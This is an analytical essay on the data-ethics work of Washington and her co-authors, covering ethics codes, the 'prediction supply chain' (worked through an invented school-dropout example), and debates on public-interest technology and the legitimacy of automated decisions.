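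Washington and Rhue find similar problems in medical triage and contact tracing. One healthcare algorithm used past spending to measure how ill patients were, which favoured wealthier patients. Phone apps that warned people of possible exposure would alert a driver far more often than someone working from home, and a driver without sick leave would lose income by isolating.

The testing example is the most convincing because one rule there does feed into another. In much of the rest, separate systems make the same false assumption, that workers control whom they meet, which is a simpler explanation than a cascade of failures. The statement also doesn't show that these rules decided what happened to Hargrove. Its comparison of exposure to the virus with exposure of personal data is looser still, although Data & Society's *Essentially Unprotected* (2023) later reported that employers had used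 digital tools to monitor essential workers' health behaviour. *Tracing the Invisible* (Washington and Rhue, 2021), an article that grew out of this work, argues that testing and tracing technology did little to limit the virus's spread, partly because it served only the most visible parts of society.

The recourse Washington had proposed to Congress would not have helped the driver much. If he had appealed, the testing site and the hospital could each have shown that it had applied its criteria correctly. Washington and Rhue recommend evaluating such systems together, from the point of view of one person who has to deal with all of them.

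## Teaching data scientists and defining the public interest, 2020–2026

Anyone who evaluates a system from the point of view of the people it affects must first decide which people to consider. By 2020, many companies and professional associations had published codes of ethics that promised to benefit society as a whole. Washington and Rachel Kuo, a media researcher at New York University, doubted that society had a single interest that these codes could serve.

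### What the ethics codes contain

In *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?* (2020), Washington and Kuo examined 15 ethics codes on data science, artificial intelligence and related fields. Five came from Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and the data broker Acxiom. The other ten came from associations, including the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in software. Seven researchers independently labelled the passages in every code and compared their labels each week. The team also counted words by computer.

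"Consumer", "customer" and "client" appeared 122 times in the corporate codes and 27 times in the associations' codes, or about 6.0 and 1.1 times per 1,000 words. Words connected with people in general were about equally common in both sets, at 77 and 76 per 1,000. The difference in the first group of words may be due in large part to Acxiom, which used "consumer" more than anyone else.

The codes were also vague about who should act. Google's principles repeated "we will" without identifying the "we", and Intel treated AI as an independent entity. Some of the advice was better suited to a consultant who can turn down a job than to an employee whose organisation controls the work.

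Washington and Kuo took their title from an essay by the sociologist Howard Becker, who described a "hierarchy of credibility". People at the top of an institution get to define what is good for everyone, while those at the bottom know what happens to them but have their accounts dismissed as complaints. A corrections department may think COMPAS makes the public safer, while a low-risk man from a heavily policed neighbourhood goes to prison because of a wrong score. A promise to benefit society doesn't settle their disagreement. Washington and Kuo use the term "digital differential vulnerability" for the greater harm that vulnerable groups suffer when technology is used to pursue a single idea of the social good.

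They supplemented the codes with interviews with 30 community organisers. One campaigned for Dalits, the people South Asia's caste system ranks lowest. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had met Dalit activists about their safety and posed with a poster attacking caste hierarchy. After Hindu nationalists protested, the company's head of legal affairs apologised and said Twitter had failed to be impartial. The organiser thought the company had sided with the people harassing her community.

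The interviews are good evidence that a neutrality policy can leave some users less safe than others. They are weaker evidence about ethics codes, because Washington and Kuo note that Twitter and Facebook, which the organisers discussed at length, had not yet issued any. A more direct test would compare a company's code with the experiences of people its products had harmed.

Washington and Kuo still supported ethics codes but wanted them improved. They suggested that organisations write separate documents for their customers, and that professional associations say how much freedom an employee has to act ethically. They also wanted technologists to check whether a goal such as better housing already belonged to a political process, since some problems might need a political solution before a technical one could work.

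### Two courses at New York University

Washington told Congress in 2019 that she taught two graduate courses, one of them for people who run schools and colleges. NYU Steinhardt lists the topics of its course *Management and Ethics of Data* as research ethics, privacy, data collection and mining, and the life cycle of data, and describes the aim as "recognizing the person behind the numbers".

The other course, Ethics of Data Science, was not originally hers. *Ethics of Data Science* (Norén, 2018) describes a version with the same course number that used case studies to cover informed consent, discrimination and privacy. Washington's description, in a copy of her teaching page, *New York University Courses*, emphasises prediction more. Students examine what happens to society when people draw conclusions about human behaviour from "digital abstractions", and they learn to spot moral ambiguities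 and design principled projects. In her interview with Rutgers University, she also stressed to students of artificial intelligence how long humans have been organising knowledge.

Many universities were starting similar courses. Barocas's *Ethics and Policy in Data Science* (2017) promised to teach Cornell students where and why ethical issues arise when they apply data science to real problems. A crowdsourced list had about 200 such classes by 2018, according to Ben Green's *Data Science as Political Action*. Washington's approach is easier to distinguish from these courses in her book, which attaches moral questions to the steps of making a prediction.

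### The prediction supply chain

The abstract of Washington's *Ethical Data Science* (2023) presents the "prediction supply chain" as a way to organise critical thinking, from gathering data to learning from the results. According to the abstract, predictions contain the preferences of the administrators who commission them, and these preferences often ignore people with little power. The chapter titles list the steps in order as source, model, compare, optimise and learn, followed by a chapter called "Show us your work or someone gets hurt".

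Consider an invented school district that wants to predict which pupils will drop out so that it can offer them tutoring.

At the **source** step, a data science student should ask how the records came about. Suppose two boys each miss 12 days of school. One boy's father phones the office, which excuses 10 of the absences. The other boy's mother can't make calls at work, so all 12 of his count as unexcused. A program that uses unexcused absences will rate the second boy as a higher risk partly because of his mother's job.

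The district needs to know whether the model predicts which pupils will drop out. Of 1,000 past pupils, 200 left early, but only 120 of them dropped out, while the other 80 moved to other schools. A model trained on all 200 would learn to flag children whose families move house.

To compare pupils fairly, the student needs to ask whether the comparison group resembles the person being judged. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 grew up locally and 100 had recently arrived from abroad. Among the locals, 90 had low reading scores, and 45 of those (50%) dropped out. Among the newcomers, 40 had low scores because they were still learning English, and eight of those (20%) dropped out. A program that pools the groups counts 53 dropouts among 130 low scorers and assigns every low scorer a 41% risk, which is about twice the actual rate for the newcomers and too low for the locals.

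The district has 100 tutoring places, so it also has to decide what to optimise. Without tutoring, 60 of the 100 pupils with the highest scores would drop out. Tutoring would reduce this only to 55, because many of them leave to earn money. Among the next 100 pupils, it would reduce dropouts from 30 to 15. If the district optimises the predictive value of its flags, it will tutor the first group and prevent five dropouts instead of 15. The student should ask who chose the measure. Washington made the same point in her 2017 talk on data science reasoning, a phrase she also uses in this chapter's title.

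When the district tries to learn from the results, it needs to know whether its own actions have changed them. Suppose it tutors the second group and 15 pupils drop out. If it retrains the program without recording who had tutoring, the program will estimate the group's risk at 15% instead of 30%. The next year's pupils could then lose the help that had worked.

Finally, the district should let parents find out which records, comparison group and rule determined whether their child got a place. The mother who can't phone from work could then explain her child's absences. Nobody could have worked out the reason from the attendance file.

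The method could be useful to people who don't write code. In the example, the school secretary knows how absences get excused, and a language teacher knows what a newcomer's reading score means. The steps require several kinds of knowledge, and Washington's abstract invites data scientists to think like chefs, painters, historians, librarians, philosophers and architects.

Sean Gordon, a former data protection officer, gave the book three stars out of five in his Law Gazette review, *Creating algorithms that serve the public good*. He praised its clear language and real cases but found its returns to the supply chain repetitive, and advised general readers not to read it straight through. He also reports Washington's view that the people whose data a project uses should ideally benefit from it. He describes the method as making each link "as neutral as possible", which is hard to reconcile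 with the 2020 article, in which Washington and Kuo call the neutrality of technology platforms a myth.

Starting the supply chain with data is a weakness. By the time the student asks her first question, the district has already decided to pay for only 100 tutoring places and to ration them using a prediction. She could get every step right without asking whether the district should have hired more tutors.

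### Politics and professional judgement

Green, who wrote his essay at Harvard, would begin with the decision about tutors. He argues that data science needs politics, meaning the ways a society distributes rights, status and resources, rather than party politics. He writes that even a risk score free of racial bias could perpetuate injustice by hindering deeper reform of the criminal justice system.

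He objects that ethics codes treat technology as an unstoppable force that people can only design more carefully, rarely include a means of enforcement, and don't specify which outcomes are just. He cites a small experiment in which showing software engineers the ACM code had no effect on their behaviour. He also says technology companies have used the language of ethics to resist regulation.

One of his historical examples is the traffic engineers whom American cities hired in the 1920s as disinterested experts. They retimed the signals to keep cars moving, assuming that efficient traffic was good for everyone. This was a political choice, whether or not they saw it as one, and it helped turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong.

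Washington agrees with much of this. She and Kuo criticise codes for treating bias as a technical fault with no political history, and their advice to look for an existing political process is close to Green's position. But she keeps trying to improve codes and working methods, while Green thinks codes cannot settle conflicts between values. He has the better argument about the number of tutors, which no professional code could determine. That doesn't mean the data scientist should determine it, since voters can remove a school board but not its analyst. Green accepts that data scientists will disagree about politics and wants them to debate their choices openly. In a public agency, that debate has to include the people affected by the result.

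Barocas and boyd (2017), in *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, defend practitioners against the charge of carelessness. They interviewed data scientists and found that many dealt with ethical problems without calling them that. Data scientists have to make moral judgements when they clean an incomplete file, choose a tolerable error rate or give up some accuracy for a model that people can understand. One interviewee couldn't decide whether to include gender in his data, because including it would let him test the model for bias but stop him from saying that gender had played no part. When asked directly about ethics, many practitioners said it was not their area.

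Barocas and boyd also think some disputes, including the one over COMPAS, come from conflicting values rather than inattention. They write that critics who offer only vague recommendations leave data scientists feeling misunderstood.

The supply chain addresses part of this complaint, because its questions are about work that data scientists already do. Washington and Kuo likewise found little practical advice in the codes, and they suggested interviewing technologists about what they need. But Barocas and boyd rely on practitioners' accounts of their own care, and careful professionals catch some errors more easily than others. In the school example, a good analyst would probably notice the 80 transfers, because they make the prediction less accurate. She has less reason to notice the 40 newcomers, who hardly affect overall accuracy, or the unexcused absences, which might even improve it.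 Finding those problems takes someone who knows the families, which is a good reason to follow Washington in bringing in people from outside the profession.

### Who counts as the public

Washington and Deirdre Mulligan, who had written about software procurement as policy, discussed the public interest with Jenna Burrell in Data & Society's *What Is the Public Interest?* Data & Society's introduction said that governments, unlike businesses, serve constituents rather than customers and have to deal with unions and advocacy groups as well as individuals. The participants were to consider who is included in "the public" and who is left out.

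In *Public Interest* (2024), Washington and Cheung use public interest law as one model. They go back to a 1905 speech in which Louis Brandeis complained that the best lawyers all served industrialists and left nobody to argue for the poor. Changing this took institutions, including law school clinics, federal money for legal aid from 1974 and court-appointed lawyers. Washington had made the same comparison in a 2022 piece for The Hill, *Public interest technology must be for everyone*, where she asked why people trust technologists who "build demos and disappear" when they wouldn't trust a lawyer who worked on a case for one day. The comparison works well as an argument for lasting support but is less helpful in deciding what to build, because a legal aid lawyer has a client who can say what she wants, while a technologist working for "the public" may hear from several groups that want different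 things.

In an essay, Washington and Joanne Cheung use Central Park to show how one group can speak for everyone. New York took part of the park's 775 acres from Seneca Village, a community of free Black landowners. Black men in the state needed $250 worth of property to vote, so those who lost their land also lost the vote. By their figures, ten of the city's 100 eligible Black voters lived in the village. Their point about the vote doesn't depend on when the village existed, which they mistakenly place after the Civil War. Work on the park began in 1857, four years before the war.

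Washington and Cheung also cite a case that challenges an assumption of Washington's own field. Bengaluru, in India, won praise for putting land records online in 2006, but research by Bhuvaneswari Raman found that this made it easier to steal land from owners with little technical expertise. Although everyone could read the records, some people could not use them or defend a claim against someone who had. When documents were incomplete, the authorities gave only the affluent the benefit of the doubt.

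Private companies bring further interests into public projects. New York let developers add ten square feet of building for every square foot of open space they provided, which is how Zuccotti Park came about. When the Occupy Wall Street protesters camped there in 2011, the owners banned tents and lying down, then used the new rules to evict them. The city had specified exactly how much extra building the developer could have in return for the space, but had not secured the public's right to decide how to use it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued people for alleged welfare overpayments, Washington and Cheung say the government gave contractors a share of the money recovered. Under such a contract, a contractor can earn as much from a false debt as from a real one unless it has to return its share.

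Their better model is the ramp that lets wheelchairs cross a kerb. Disability activists in Berkeley built one without a permit in the 1970s, and federal law later required such ramps. People with pushchairs and luggage benefited too. But the early ramps caused problems for people with poor sight, so designers added bumps to mark the edge of the road. The example supports starting with the people a standard design excludes. It is an unusually easy case, though, because everyone can use the same ramp, while a tutoring place given to one pupil is not available to another.

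Washington and Cheung end with a test that requires a project in the public interest to have broad support, benefit more than one group and harm more than one group. The last condition seems wrong. If New York had also demolished a poor white neighbourhood for Central Park, the project would have come closer to passing while doing more harm. The kerb ramp with bumps, their own best example, might fail because it harms hardly anyone. Requiring broad support is also a doubtful way to protect minorities, since the Berkeley activists had to act before they had a permit.

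Their demand to "make the implicit negotiations between varied interests explicit" is more useful. The school district could publish both of its options for the 100 tutoring places. One would help the pupils most likely to drop out and keep five in school, while the other would keep 15 in school but turn away those at greatest risk. Parents could then argue about the choice or ask for another 100 places. Publishing the trade-off wouldn't by itself make it fair. The owners in Seneca Village could see that the city was taking their land, but they had too few votes to stop it.

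### Legitimacy and recent statements

Open bargaining also raises the question of who has the right to make the final decision. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* separates legitimacy from the fairness or accuracy of a decision. Even if a benefits agency's software accused only people who had committed fraud, the agency could still lack the authority to let software make accusations. The reading list for the conversation with Mulligan included *The Automated Administrative State*, by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron. They argue that agencies owe their authority partly to their expertise and flexibility, so an agency that hands decisions to software gives up some of its justification. They would let agencies automate only where the tool strengthens those qualities.

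Washington's "Machine-Readable Legitimacy" (2025) draws on her experience building information systems in Congress, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Congress began work in 1997 on a standard for legislative documents in XML, a format that both people and programs can read (Government Publishing Office, *Data Standardization*). Its official documents now exist in digital and paper form, but the paper version is still the official record, according to a public presentation by the Congressional Data Task Force (2026). If a digital copy of a law contained the wrong starting date for a benefit, an agency's software could refuse thousands of claims before anyone checked the paper, and each claimant would need to know that the paper had greater authority.

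After moving to Duke in 2025, Washington told the Sanford School of Public Policy that technology is "a powerful mechanism of distribution". This is close to Green's view of politics, which he describes with Harold Lasswell's phrase "who gets what, when, how". She added that technology alone is never the solution, and listed regulations, standards and corporate policy among the things that shape computer systems. In 2019 she had told Congress that the central issue was each organisation's internal data policy. She gave regulation more equal weight in the later interview, but a short interview is weak evidence that she has changed her mind.
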